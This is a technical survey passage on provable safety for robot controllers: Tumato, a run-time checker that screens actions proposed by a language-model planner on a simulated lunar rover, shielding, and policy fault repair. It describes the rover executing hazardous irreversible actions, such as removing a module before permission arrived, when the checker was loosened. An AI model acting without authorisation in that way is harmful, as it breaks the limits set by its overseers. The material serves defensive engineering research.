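Tumato proves a whole policy safe before the robot moves. Nobody can do this for a language model that works out repair steps on the spot, and it is often too hard for a neural network trained by trial and error. A designer can still use such a planner by putting a separate program, a checker, between it and the robot. The planner proposes an action, and the robot executes it only if the action is safe in the checker's model.

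A very simple checker is enough for the factory robot, because in permitted states it has to reject only `move_to_corridor` at a workstation with the belt running. The robot then keeps to the belt rule whatever the planner proposes. The proof by induction still works because it depends on every executed action passing the one-step test, not on how the planner chose it. If the robot does nothing after a rejection, it stays in a permitted state. The checker tests only for safety, so it does not guarantee any deliveries.

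### A lunar rover that may act on guesses

*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a simulated rover that looks after an uncrewed base near the Moon's south pole. A language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, plans the rover's repairs and deliveries. In the paper's main example, a power unit has switched itself off, and a reset does not help because a module inside has failed. The inventory lists a spare, but the spare is defective. The only working modules are in live units, and pulling one out permanently damages its connector, so the rover needs permission from Earth to take one. Permission takes about five minutes to arrive, and Earth will soon sink below the horizon.

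The checker keeps a record of 355 or 368 facts, depending on the mission, and marks each as true, false or undecided. It starts with facts the designers trust, such as the positions of the units. After that, only measurements can change the record. The planner may base guesses on the inventory, but neither the inventory nor the language model's output enters the record. After each action, the checker compares the intended effects with sensor readings. If the readings are inconclusive, for instance because the camera cannot see where the gripper put a box, the checker marks the effect as undecided.

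An action is irreversible if, once it has changed the state, no sequence of reversible actions can restore the previous state. The rover has two such actions: removing a module from a live unit, and handing over cargo at its destination, where the cargo locks into place. The checker applies a different test to each class:

- A reversible action may start unless the record marks one of its preconditions as false.
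- An irreversible action may start only if the record marks all its preconditions as true.

The two tests differ only when it is unknown whether a precondition holds. The rover may reach for a spare where the inventory lists one, because finding the slot empty would only waste time. If the attempt fails, the planner cannot rely on the same guess again until a measurement shows whether it is correct.

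Before an irreversible action, the checker finds the quickest set of measurements that settles every undecided precondition in time. Reading a serial plate takes 5.7 seconds. Identifying an item in the gripper takes 153.6 seconds, because the rover has to put it down, read its plate and pick it up again. Permission from Earth is also a precondition, and only a radio request can settle it. The request takes 308.5 seconds, so if Earth drops below the horizon 925 seconds into the mission, the rover must send it within the first 616.5 seconds.

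### Why the theorem holds for any planner

Huang and colleagues prove that the rover never starts an irreversible action while one of its preconditions is false, whatever the planner proposes and however wrong the inventory is. The proof assumes that

- the trusted initial facts are true,
- an action changes only the facts listed among its effects,
- any other change, such as a breaker tripping, shows up in the equipment data that the checker reads just before every action, and nothing changes between the reading and the action,
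- every measurement and every conclusive judgment about an effect is correct.

The proof shows by induction that every fact the record marks as true or false is marked correctly. This holds at the start by the first assumption, and a measurement enters a correct value. After an action, a conclusive judgment also enters a correct value, while an inconclusive one enters "undecided", which cannot be wrong. All other facts stay the same in both the world and the record. Therefore, when the checker finds all preconditions of an irreversible action marked as true, they are true. The proof does not depend on the planner because the planner cannot write to the record.

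This guarantee is narrower than Tumato's. It covers an action's preconditions, not its outcomes, so the designers must write preconditions that rule out every dangerous outcome.

It also provides little assurance about reversible actions. Huang and colleagues assume that a reversible action with a false precondition stops without changing anything. This is plausible when a gripper closes on an empty slot, but it would be wrong for the factory robot. `move_to_corridor` would count as reversible, so the checker would let the robot drive off even if the robot did not know whether its belt was on. The designer would have to apply the strict test to this action even though the robot can undo it.

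The rover has a similar problem. Huang and colleagues classify actions by their intended effects, so they count picking up and putting down an item as reversible. But the rover dropped an item in 10 of 196 such actions, and this alternative effect is irreversible because the rover cannot pick anything up from the ground. Five runs failed with an item out of reach.

### Testing the rover

Huang and colleagues first ran 254,000 simplified trials, in which a search program replaced the language model and random outcomes replaced the rover's physics. They counted an irreversible action with a false precondition as hazardous. In 21,000 trials with correct measurements, the checker let no hazardous action through, even when every inventory entry was false. Corrupting the plans, by moving the irreversible action to the front or deleting the measurement before it, made no difference either. Because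 these trials satisfy the theorem's assumptions, the result mainly shows that the program implements the rule correctly.

A permissive rule, tested for comparison, lets any action start unless one of its preconditions is known to be false. It led to a hazardous action in about 7 per cent of the same trials. Corrupting the plans hardly changed this rate, because few plans made under this rule included a measurement before an irreversible action. Of 1,938 uncorrupted plans with an irreversible action, only 48 did.

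A further 121 runs used the language model in a detailed physical simulation with 16 missions. In the 58 runs with the checker, the model proposed an irreversible action with an undecided precondition 19 times, and the researchers inserted four more such proposals. The checker withheld all 23. In the 36 runs under the permissive rule, the rover executed all 21 such proposals, and eight were hazardous. Six times the rover handed cargo over onto an occupied stand, and the cargo ended up on the ground. Twice it pulled a module out of a live unit before Earth had replied, and Earth then refused permission.

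The measurement before an irreversible action was usually a single plate reading, which took 5.7 seconds, but preparing for it could take much longer. In one delivery, the rover needed an empty gripper to read a plate but had already picked up the cargo. Putting the cargo down, reading the plate and picking the cargo up again took about eight minutes.

### Does the task get done?

A checker that rejected every action would also satisfy the theorem. Huang and colleagues give a separate theorem for completion. It requires that the planner always finds a plan of at most 16 steps if one exists, that every action has some chance of working, and that the mission never becomes unsolvable. Every run then ends with probability 1, either with the goal confirmed by measurements or in a "certified hold".

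In a certified hold, the rover stops and names an irreversible action that it cannot safely execute for the rest of the mission, for instance because Earth has refused permission. A hold does not prove that the mission is impossible. The rover also stops if the planner asks for permission after the deadline, and an unreliable planner might do this for permission it does not need, ending a mission that could have been finished another way.

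Nobody can prove that a language model always finds a plan, so the evidence has to come from running it. Of the 58 runs with the checker, 48 succeeded. Five failed because an item was out of reach, and four ended in a hold, three of them because the researchers had set Earth to refuse. In the remaining run, the rover finished the job but could not confirm it.

The language model did best where the cause of the fault was missing from the checker's model. In one mission, a closed radiator shutter makes a power unit overheat again after every reset, but the checker's model lists no effect connecting the shutter to the overheating, so Tumato could not derive the repair. The language model inferred the cause and completed all 18 ordinary runs on six missions of this kind.

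Huang and colleagues also compared the rover running the language model with procedures written by hand in PLEXIL, a NASA language for executing plans. On seven missions with unforeseen complications, the procedures completed none, while the rover with the language model succeeded in 20 of 21 runs. An engineer then spent 39 minutes revising the procedures for six missions, and the revised procedures handled four of them. On routine deliveries, the procedures took a median of 464 seconds, compared with 1,201 for the rover with the language model.

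These times exclude calls to the language model, because Huang and colleagues stopped the mission clock during each one. The calls took a median total of 744 seconds per run, longer than the 616.5 seconds in which the rover may have to send its request to Earth. A slow planner does not weaken the safety theorem, because the checker tests each action just before it starts, but the delay could cause many more missions to miss their deadlines.

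Applying the strict test to every action would not help. It prevented hazardous actions equally well in the simplified trials, but the rover sometimes got stuck holding an item. It needed an empty gripper to check whether a shelf was free, but it could not put the item down until it knew the shelf was free. In the detailed simulation, the strict rule and the mixed rule each succeeded in 25 of 27 runs on the nine harder missions. Under the strict rule, the median run took 1.5 times as long as the fastest run on the same mission, compared with 1.1 times under the mixed rule.

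### Shields and backup policies

The rover can wait after the checker rejects an action, but a truck at full speed needs another action immediately. In shielding, the checker replaces an unsafe proposed action with a safe one.

Model predictive shielding replaces rejected actions with those of a backup policy, usually one that brings the robot to a stop. A state is recoverable if the backup policy leads from it to a safe resting state within N steps. The shield simulates the proposed action and then the backup policy to check whether the action leads to a recoverable state. If it does, the shield executes the proposed action. Otherwise, it executes the backup policy's action.

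Suppose the truck on its line changes its speed by at most one unit and then moves that many cells. Stopping from speed v takes

(v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 cells.

The truck is at speed 3 with eight cells left, and the learned policy selects acceleration. That would put the truck at speed 4 with four cells left, but it would need six to stop, so the shield applies the brakes instead.

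The safety proof is another induction. If the robot starts in a recoverable state, an approved proposal leads to a recoverable state by definition. The backup action does too, because the rest of the backup policy's route still ends in a safe resting state. The shield never computes the unsafe region, but it may reject safe actions, because a safe state is recoverable only if this particular backup policy can bring the robot to rest within N steps. With N = 2, the shield would never accept speed 3, since stopping from there takes three steps.

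A backup policy that only brakes can also keep a robot from making progress. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) adds a planner that looks for a better replacement action. In the example, the truck could keep its speed at 3, which would leave five cells when it needs only three to stop. The planner searches a few steps ahead for the action sequence that makes the most progress through recoverable states. If it finds none, the shield uses the ordinary backup action, so safety does not depend on the search. The learned policy also trains on the planner's choices and gradually needs fewer corrections.

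Banerjee and colleagues tested this in 13 simulated tasks. In the eight with moving obstacles, such as rotating walls with a gap, the figures in their results table average about 21 interventions per episode, compared with 90 for the ordinary shield. (Their text gives 24.7 and 124.1, but the 76 per cent reduction in their introduction matches the table.) In one of the hardest tasks, the ordinary shield kept pushing the robot back from the first gap, and most of its runs never got through. Three methods that only discouraged violations during training still caused up to 12 violations per episode on average and did not score above zero in any of these eight tasks.

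The proof requires a perfect model that includes the movements of all obstacles and gives every action exactly one result. If actions had several outcomes, the backup policy would have to work after each of them, and the number of runs to simulate could grow exponentially with N. Banerjee and colleagues expect that their method can be extended to random outcomes, as others have extended the ordinary shield. Each search took about 0.4 seconds in unoptimized code, during which a robot moving at 2 metres per second would travel about 80 centimetres.

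### Finding faults in a learned policy

A developer can also look for dangerous choices before deploying the robot. Jain and colleagues define a fault as a safe state paired with the policy's action there, when at least one outcome of that action is unsafe.

If no shield stops the truck from accelerating, it reaches speed 4 with four cells left. It then brakes to speed 3 with one cell left, brakes again, and runs past the end. The crash follows a braking action, but the fault is the acceleration two steps earlier. By the time of that last braking action, no policy could have saved the truck.

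To find faults, Jain and colleagues first need runs that end badly, which are rare if the policy is reasonably good. Their program therefore estimates how far each possible outcome is from a fail state, for instance by the number of cells left, and favours the closest. In most of their non-deterministic problems, this found many more unsafe runs than choosing outcomes evenly at random.

The program then works backwards along each unsafe run and decides which states were safe, using TarjanSafe or one of the other algorithms compared. TarjanSafe found at least one fault in 86 per cent of the unsafe runs, and nearly always exactly one in each of these. A run can contain several faults because a dangerous action may turn out well by chance, and a later one may then turn out badly.

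### Repairing the faults

In *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, Cascioli, Jain and colleagues use these faults to repair policies. Their policies are sets of 20 decision trees trained to imitate neural networks. For a given state, each tree leads to a leaf that holds a score for every action. The policy adds up each action's scores and picks the applicable action with the highest total.

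An optimization program repairs a fault by changing the scores as little as possible so that the faulty action no longer ranks first. Only the leaves that the faulty states reach need new scores. Other states also reach these leaves, so one repair may remove similar faults in those states. If two faulty states share all their leaves but need different actions, the program adds a tree that separates them.

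The new action may also be unsafe, because the repair only guarantees that it differs from the old one. The program therefore searches for faults again and repairs them, keeping all earlier repairs. When it finds no more faults, it tries to verify the whole policy. Cascioli and colleagues prove that with unlimited time and memory, this process ends with a safe policy if there are finitely many states and every starting state is safe.

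They measured the share of starting states from which the policy could end in a fail state, and the share of runs that reached the goal. Beluga is a logistics problem from Airbus, and the numbers in brackets distinguish versions of the truck problem:

| Problem | Unsafe starting states, before and after | Runs reaching the goal, before and after | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beluga with 5 jigs | 100% → 0% | 69.4% → 100% | proved safe |
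| One-way truck (30, 20) | 100% → 1.2% | 0% → 98.8% | timed out |
| Two-way truck (30, 20) | 80.9% → 0.3% | 0% → 0% | timed out |
| Two-way truck on ice (15, 10) | 100% → 0% | 17.2% → 13.8% | proved safe |
| Eight blocks, one of two variants | 1.3% → 0% | 91.8% → 37.3% | timed out |

Verification proved the repaired policy safe in six cases. In most of the others it ran out of time or memory, so a result of 0 per cent in those cases means only that no unsafe run occurred during the evaluation.

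Cascioli and colleagues write that the repairs did not make policies worse at reaching their goals, except in the blocks problem, where they caused the policy to loop. Their table also shows a smaller drop in goal-reaching for the two-way truck on ice. In the larger two-way problem, the truck rarely breaks the rule after the repair but still never reaches its goal.

The repairs carried over to other states. In the larger one-way problem, 1.2 per cent of starting states remained unsafe after the full repair, compared with 95.3 per cent when the program blocked only the exact faults it had found.

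### What each method proves, and at what cost

| Method | What it proves | When the check takes place | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumato | no modelled outcome of a selected action is a fail state | before the robot moves | one constraint problem per valid state; 75 seconds for 2,688 states |
| Lunar checker | no irreversible action starts with a false precondition | before each action | a lookup, plus a small search for measurements; each language model call takes about 16 seconds |
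| Model predictive shielding | the backup policy can always bring the robot to rest safely | before each action | a simulation of up to N steps, plus about 0.4 seconds if a planner looks for a replacement |
| Fault repair | the faults found are gone; the whole policy is safe only if verification succeeds | before the robot moves | seconds to hours, and up to 12 hours per verification attempt |

Tumato is the only one of the four that also plans for its goals in every valid state, but it has to solve a problem for each of those states, even if the robot never visits most of them. A run-time check deals only with the states that come up, so it can be used on models with far too many states to list, but it may not reveal a difficulty until the robot is already at work. The lunar rover does not detect that it cannot finish a repair until Earth refuses permission, whereas Tumato would have reported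 before launch that no policy guarantees the repair.

As the 5 × 5 grid showed, a one-step test may let a robot into a state with no safe action. A run-time checker could avoid this by using Schmalz and Jain's iPI algorithm to test whether every possible next state is safe. This would usually be fast enough for a slow rover, but a fast vehicle needs an answer by a fixed deadline, and iPI can take much longer on a large model. A shield avoids this timing problem by simulating a fixed number of steps.

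A designer can combine these methods. Repairing a policy before deployment removes many of the choices that a shield would otherwise have to override. The shield can then catch faults that the tests missed, as long as the robot starts in a recoverable state and behaves as the model predicts.

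## What the guarantee assumes about the robot

A safety proof about a model applies to the real robot only if the model describes that robot correctly. Gorostiaga, Zudaire and colleagues explain this for drones in *Assumption Monitoring of Temporal Task Planning Using Stream Runtime Verification*. An operator wants to know that certain real-world assumptions imply a real-world result. The planner proves something simpler, that discrete assumptions imply a discrete goal. The operator must also accept that the real-world assumptions imply the discrete ones, and that the discrete goal implies the real-world result.

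For the factory robot, let x be a physical situation, down to the position of each workpiece, and let α(x) be the one of the 32 states that correctly describes it. The induction proof carries over to the real robot under six premises:

- **Outcomes.** If executing action a in situation x leads to situation x′, then α(x′) is a member of T(α(x), a).
- **Reading.** In situation x, the robot's software works with the state α(x).
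- **Transit.** Nothing harmful happens between the start and the end of an action.
- **Isolation.** Nothing changes the state except the robot's actions and the events the designer has allowed for.
- **Execution.** The software executes the policy's entry for the current state and nothing else.
- **Rules.** Every harmful situation the guarantee is meant to prevent corresponds to a fail state.

The last premise is easy to overlook. Suppose the robot is carrying a workpiece through the corridor with its belt off. It brakes hard for a pedestrian, and the workpiece slides onto the pedestrian's foot. The robot has still kept the belt rule. The model also has no variable for people, so the proof does not cover collisions with them.

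### Outcomes missing from the table

Suppose a heavy workpiece arrives at workstation 1 with so much force that it overpowers the factory robot's motors and pushes the robot into the corridor. The belt is now running in the corridor, where it must not run, even though the policy is correct and the sensors work. The table lists three outcomes for `receive_workpiece`, and the robot stays at workstation 1 in all of them.

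If the designer adds the missing outcome to the table, the one-step test rejects `receive_workpiece` in every state, because the action may now end in a fail state. No other action loads the robot, so the planner can no longer find a plan for the eight states in which the goal is to be loaded, and it returns no policy. To get one, the designer would have to change the hardware, for instance by fitting a latch that locks the robot to the workstation.

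Some omissions are harmless. For example, if `stop_conveyor` fails at a workstation, the belt keeps running, which the rule allows there. The robot reads "on" and tries again.

The designer can also miss an outcome when one value covers a wide range of situations. Suppose "low" means any battery charge below 20 per cent. At 15 per cent the robot reaches the charger, but at 0.5 per cent it may stop in the corridor. The outcomes premise has to hold for every situation that a state covers, so the designer must either list stopping in the corridor as an outcome or split "low" into two values.

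How often real robots meet unlisted outcomes is largely unknown. Vermaelen and Holvoet measured planning time and problem size for the factory robot, but not how often its actions had results missing from the table. The rate at which the lunar rover dropped items comes from a simulation. Huang and colleagues cite a case from a real mission, in which the Mars rover Spirit broke through a crust in the ground in 2009 and got stuck, and months of commands failed to free it. This case shows how serious the outcome of an ordinary drive can be, but a single case can't establish a rate.

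An operator can estimate from a robot's log how often its actions will produce a kind of outcome nobody has seen before. A method that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good divides the number of kinds of outcome that have occurred exactly once by the total number of actions. If 20,000 actions include four such kinds, about one action in 5,000 will produce a new kind. The estimate assumes constant conditions, so it no longer applies after a change of floor covering or workpiece supplier.

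### The monitoring module

The robot has a camera, a laser scanner, proximity sensors, and infrared sensors that help it line up with a workstation. The monitoring module turns their readings into values of the four state variables. This module is necessary because the approach uses discrete variables, which Vermaelen and Holvoet describe as one of its main limitations.

Suppose the belt sensor reads "off" while the belt is running. The robot has just picked up a workpiece at workstation 1, and the policy entry for "loaded, belt off" is `move_to_corridor`. The robot drives into the corridor with its belt running. Each action is correct for the sensed state, so the log shows no violation.

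The module can also be wrong when every sensor works. If a heavy workpiece jams the belt, the module may report "off" because the belt is still, although the motor has power. If the battery is low, the policy then sends the robot to the charger, and the belt may start again if the workpiece shakes loose while the robot is on its way. The robot cannot execute `stop_conveyor` before it leaves, because that action requires the belt to be on and the module reports "off". A safer module would report "on" whenever the motor has power, and the designer would change the listed outcome to match.

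The battery variable has a similar problem. If the module reports "ok" too early, the result can be worse than extra trips to the charger. A battery's voltage rises as soon as charging starts, so a module that relies on voltage alone may report "ok" almost immediately. The robot then leaves the charger with its battery nearly empty and may stop in the corridor, where it could block an escape route, even though it has followed its policy and kept the belt rule.

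When the readings are unclear, the module should report the value that makes the robot more cautious. If it wrongly reports the belt as on, the robot wastes time trying to stop it, whereas a wrong "off" can put a running belt in the corridor. The module could therefore report "on" after a single reading and "off" only after several in a row.

Smoothing noisy readings causes delay. Gorostiaga and colleagues smooth a drone's measured position before checking whether it has entered a no-fly zone. With the settings in their published program, after a sudden jump the smoothed position has moved 53 per cent of the way at the first reading, 86 per cent at the second and 99 per cent at the third. The check may therefore detect an entry a reading or two late, so the designer would need a margin around the zone.

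### How fine should the states be?

A model with too few states can leave out a danger entirely. Suppose the designer removes the corridor from the factory model, leaving three locations and 24 states, and lets the robot move directly between the two workstations. The belt is allowed to run at both workstations, so the one-step test permits this move with the belt on. The robot then crosses the floor with the belt running, which is the danger the rule was meant to prevent.

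A model with finer states avoids such gaps but takes longer to solve. Suppose the factory floor measures 20 by 30 metres and the designer replaces the four locations with cells one metre wide. That gives 600 cells and, with the other three variables, 4,800 states. At 28 milliseconds per state, the average for Vermaelen and Holvoet's larger model, planning would take a little over two minutes. Cells ten centimetres wide would give 480,000 states, and planning would take about 3.7 hours.

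These figures are too low, because smaller cells also make plans longer. If the robot moves one cell at a time, crossing the floor from corner to corner takes 48 moves with the larger cells and 498 with the smaller ones. The current limit is five steps, and each constraint problem grows with the length of the plan. With smaller cells, actions also need more alternative effects, since a drift of a few centimetres can now put the robot in a different cell.

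The designer can keep the model small by adding detail only where a rule or an outcome depends on it. The belt rule requires the model to separate the workstation from the corridor, but not to record where in the corridor the robot is. The small fixed model in *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* covers only the robot's immediate surroundings, so a larger building adds no states, but the robot has no information about distant places.

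### Between the start and end of an action

In their paper on temporal logic, Vermaelen and Holvoet describe an idealized setting in which an action leads to its effect with no states in between. On a real robot, an action takes time, and the robot may stop it before any of its effects occur.

Stopping an action halfway can be dangerous even if every outcome is in the table. Suppose a workpiece is halfway between workstation 1 and the robot when the battery runs low. The module correctly reports that the robot is at workstation 1, with its belt on and not yet loaded. Charging now has priority, so the robot follows the shortest plan, which is to stop the belt, move to the corridor, move to the charger and charge. When it drives off, the workpiece falls into the gap. The robot has still kept the rule, because the belt never runs in the corridor.

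The designer could have the module delay the battery change until the transfer is over, if the remaining charge allows it. The designer could also give the load variable a third value, "partly loaded", and add a rule that the robot must not be in the corridor while partly loaded. This would raise the number of states from 32 to 48. It would also require the designer to list "partly loaded" as a possible outcome of both transfer actions and provide an action that completes or reverses the transfer.

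A more general remedy is to add every intermediate state that a rule mentions to the action's possible outcomes. In the model without a corridor, the designer would add the corridor back and list it as a possible outcome of driving between workstations. The planner would then reject that drive while the belt is on.

### Outside interference and the execution software

Several robots may share the factory floor. Suppose one bumps into another during a delivery and pushes it into the corridor with its belt running. Under the policy described earlier, the second robot stops its belt, but somebody may get hurt first. The designer could include such collisions as events, but the planner would then reject every action that starts the belt, since a collision could follow, and the robot could no longer do its job.

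The designer therefore has to decide and write down which interference the guarantee covers. Huang and colleagues do this for the lunar rover by naming the facts that may change by themselves, such as the position of a breaker, and limiting the number of such changes per mission.

The execution software can also make a correct policy fail. Suppose it treats each command as carried out once sent, instead of waiting for the sensors to confirm the effect. At workstation 2, it sends `stop_conveyor`, assumes that the belt is off, and sends `move_to_corridor`. If the wireless network loses the first command, the software doesn't look up the policy's correct entry for "belt on", and the robot leaves with its belt running.

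A precomputed policy makes this software fairly simple, since it only has to read a state, look up its entry in the policy table, and start or stop actions. An engineer can feed it all 32 states and compare its commands with the table. That test would not reveal the lost-message error, which shows up only when a command fails.

### When the robot does not know its state

The reading premise requires the robot to know its exact state. Under partial observation, several states may fit everything it has observed. Researchers call the set of these states the belief state. Pralet and colleagues require an action to be feasible in every reachable state that looks the same to the robot. The one-step test changes in the same way. If B is the belief state, the robot may execute action a only if

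for every s in B, a is applicable in s and every state in T(s, a) satisfies the rules.

After the action, the robot collects all possible next states and removes those that contradict its new observation o:

B′ = { s′ : s′ ∈ T(s, a) for some s ∈ B, and o(s′) = o },

where o(s′) is what the robot would observe in state s′.

Suppose again that the factory robot has no belt sensor and that its last pickup failed. B then contains one state with the belt on and one with it off. Both states are safe, and a robot with a belt sensor could leave the workstation from either one without breaking the rule. Without the sensor, `move_to_corridor` fails the test because the belt may be on, and `stop_conveyor` fails because its precondition does not hold if the belt is off. The robot can only try the pickup again, even if its battery is low.

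The designer can solve this by removing the precondition of `stop_conveyor`, since a command to stop a belt that is already off does no harm. The belt is then off in both cases, so the robot can leave. This solution depends heavily on `stop_conveyor` never failing. If the designer lists failure as an alternative effect, the belt may still be on after any number of attempts. Fairness does not help, because the robot cannot tell when an attempt has succeeded.

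The algorithms for finding the unsafe region also work on belief states, but there may be far more belief states than states. A model with 32 states has 2³² − 1, or about 4.3 billion, possible belief states, one for each non-empty set of states. If only the belt is hidden, there are 48, because for each of the 16 combinations of the other variables, the robot can believe that the belt is on, that it is off, or that it could be either.

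The record that Huang and colleagues use for the lunar rover is much smaller than a list of possible states. But it marks each fact separately, so it cannot express connections between facts. If the rover knows that a spare is in one of two slots, the record marks both as undecided. When the rover finds one slot empty, the record does not show that the spare is in the other, so the rover has to measure that slot too. This simplification makes the rover take longer but does not weaken the safety proof.

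A sensor that sometimes gives wrong readings is also a case of partial observation. The designer can use one variable for the belt and another for the sensor's reading. If the reading can be wrong at any time, it can't rule out any state of the belt. A guarantee therefore needs some limit on errors, for instance that at least one of two belt sensors is always right. The module can then report "off" only when both sensors read "off". This assumption could be false if the sensors share a power supply or cable.

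### A comparison with hand-written controllers

*An empirical evaluation of a formal approach versus ad hoc implementations* (Vermaelen and Holvoet, 2025) compared Tumato with controllers that people wrote in their own way. The participants had different levels of experience in computer science. The study assessed how usable each approach was and how well it scaled to larger problems. It also assessed how well the controllers did their job, how safe they were, how they coped with uncertain outcomes, and how easily developers could adapt and extend them.

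The Tumato study concludes that the ad hoc methods gave developers some flexibility but lacked the rigorous safety guarantees of formal methods, and that the results support Tumato as an effective tool for safe autonomous systems, particularly for managing complexity. The paper presents this as the first known study of a formal approach to safe and robust autonomous behaviour to involve participants.

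The lack of guarantees is the least informative of these findings, because a controller written without a proof has no guarantee by definition. How often such controllers break a rule, and how much work it takes to fix them, are better evidence of whether a formal tool is worth learning. The study was also done by the researchers who extended Tumato, so an independent repetition would be valuable. Even a clear advantage for Tumato in turning a description into a controller would not show that the description fits a particular robot.

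### Does the proof give false assurance?

Critics of formal methods can object that a proof about a poor model is worse than no proof. Engineers who distrust a controller test it and fence off the robot. If they hear that the robot is "provably safe", they may drop these precautions, although the proof does not cover a workpiece pushing the robot into the corridor.

Silent mission failures, as Gorostiaga and colleagues call them, strengthen the objection. In these failures, the robot misses its real goal while a real-world assumption is false. The guarantee has not been broken, because it does not cover that case, and the user may believe that the mission succeeded. In one of their missions, a drone photographs an area to search for a target. The planner treats a zone as searched once the drone has photographed it. But if the drone tilts during the exposure, the picture may miss part of the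 zone, and the target could be there.

One reply is that a controller without a proof depends on the same sensors, software and surroundings. Its author also assumed some set of possible outcomes, but may never have written them down. The factory robot's specification lists 12 outcomes, which a technician can review in a few minutes without reading any code. Somebody who has seen a workpiece push the robot could point out that this outcome is missing. However, reviewers may overlook the same things as the designer, and they also have to review the monitoring module, which the specification does not describe.

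Engineers can also check assumptions while the robot is working. For the search mission, Gorostiaga and colleagues wrote a monitor that checks whether the drone stays close to its target position and tilts by no more than about three degrees from the command to take a picture until the camera responds. Another check measures how far the drone has strayed into a no-fly zone. An operator can read the results after the flight, or the drone can use them immediately to replan or abort. They demonstrated the approach in simulation and on a small real drone with a low-powered onboard computer. The monitoring language lets them calculate in advance how much memory a monitor needs, however long the flight.

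*Reasoning and state monitoring for the robust execution of robotic manipulation tasks* (2022) proposes a module that keeps an expected and an observed state and checks whether an action's conditions are met before the robot executes it. Comparing expected and observed states in a similar way would catch some of the factory robot's failures. If the belt sensor is stuck at "off", the reading after a successful pickup is "loaded, belt off", which matches none of the three listed outcomes of `receive_workpiece`. The robot could then stop and call for help before it leaves the workstation.

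The comparison would miss a module that reports "off" whenever it has sent a stop command. The model predicts "off" after `stop_conveyor`, so the report would match the prediction even if the belt were still running. Only an independent measurement, such as a sensor that counts the turns of the belt's rollers, would reveal the error.

When a monitor or an operator detects a new outcome, the designer can add it to the specification and get a new policy for the factory robot within seconds. With a hand-written controller, someone would have to find every place where the new outcome matters. Vermaelen and Holvoet also suggest that machine learning could help designers describe real systems adequately.

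These replies answer the objection when an unlisted outcome does little damage the first time it happens, as when a workpiece gets stuck. They are weaker when the outcome can injure somebody, because the designer learns of it only after it has happened. Then the factory needs protection that does not depend on the model, such as a cover over the belt or a switch that cuts the belt's power whenever the robot leaves a workstation.
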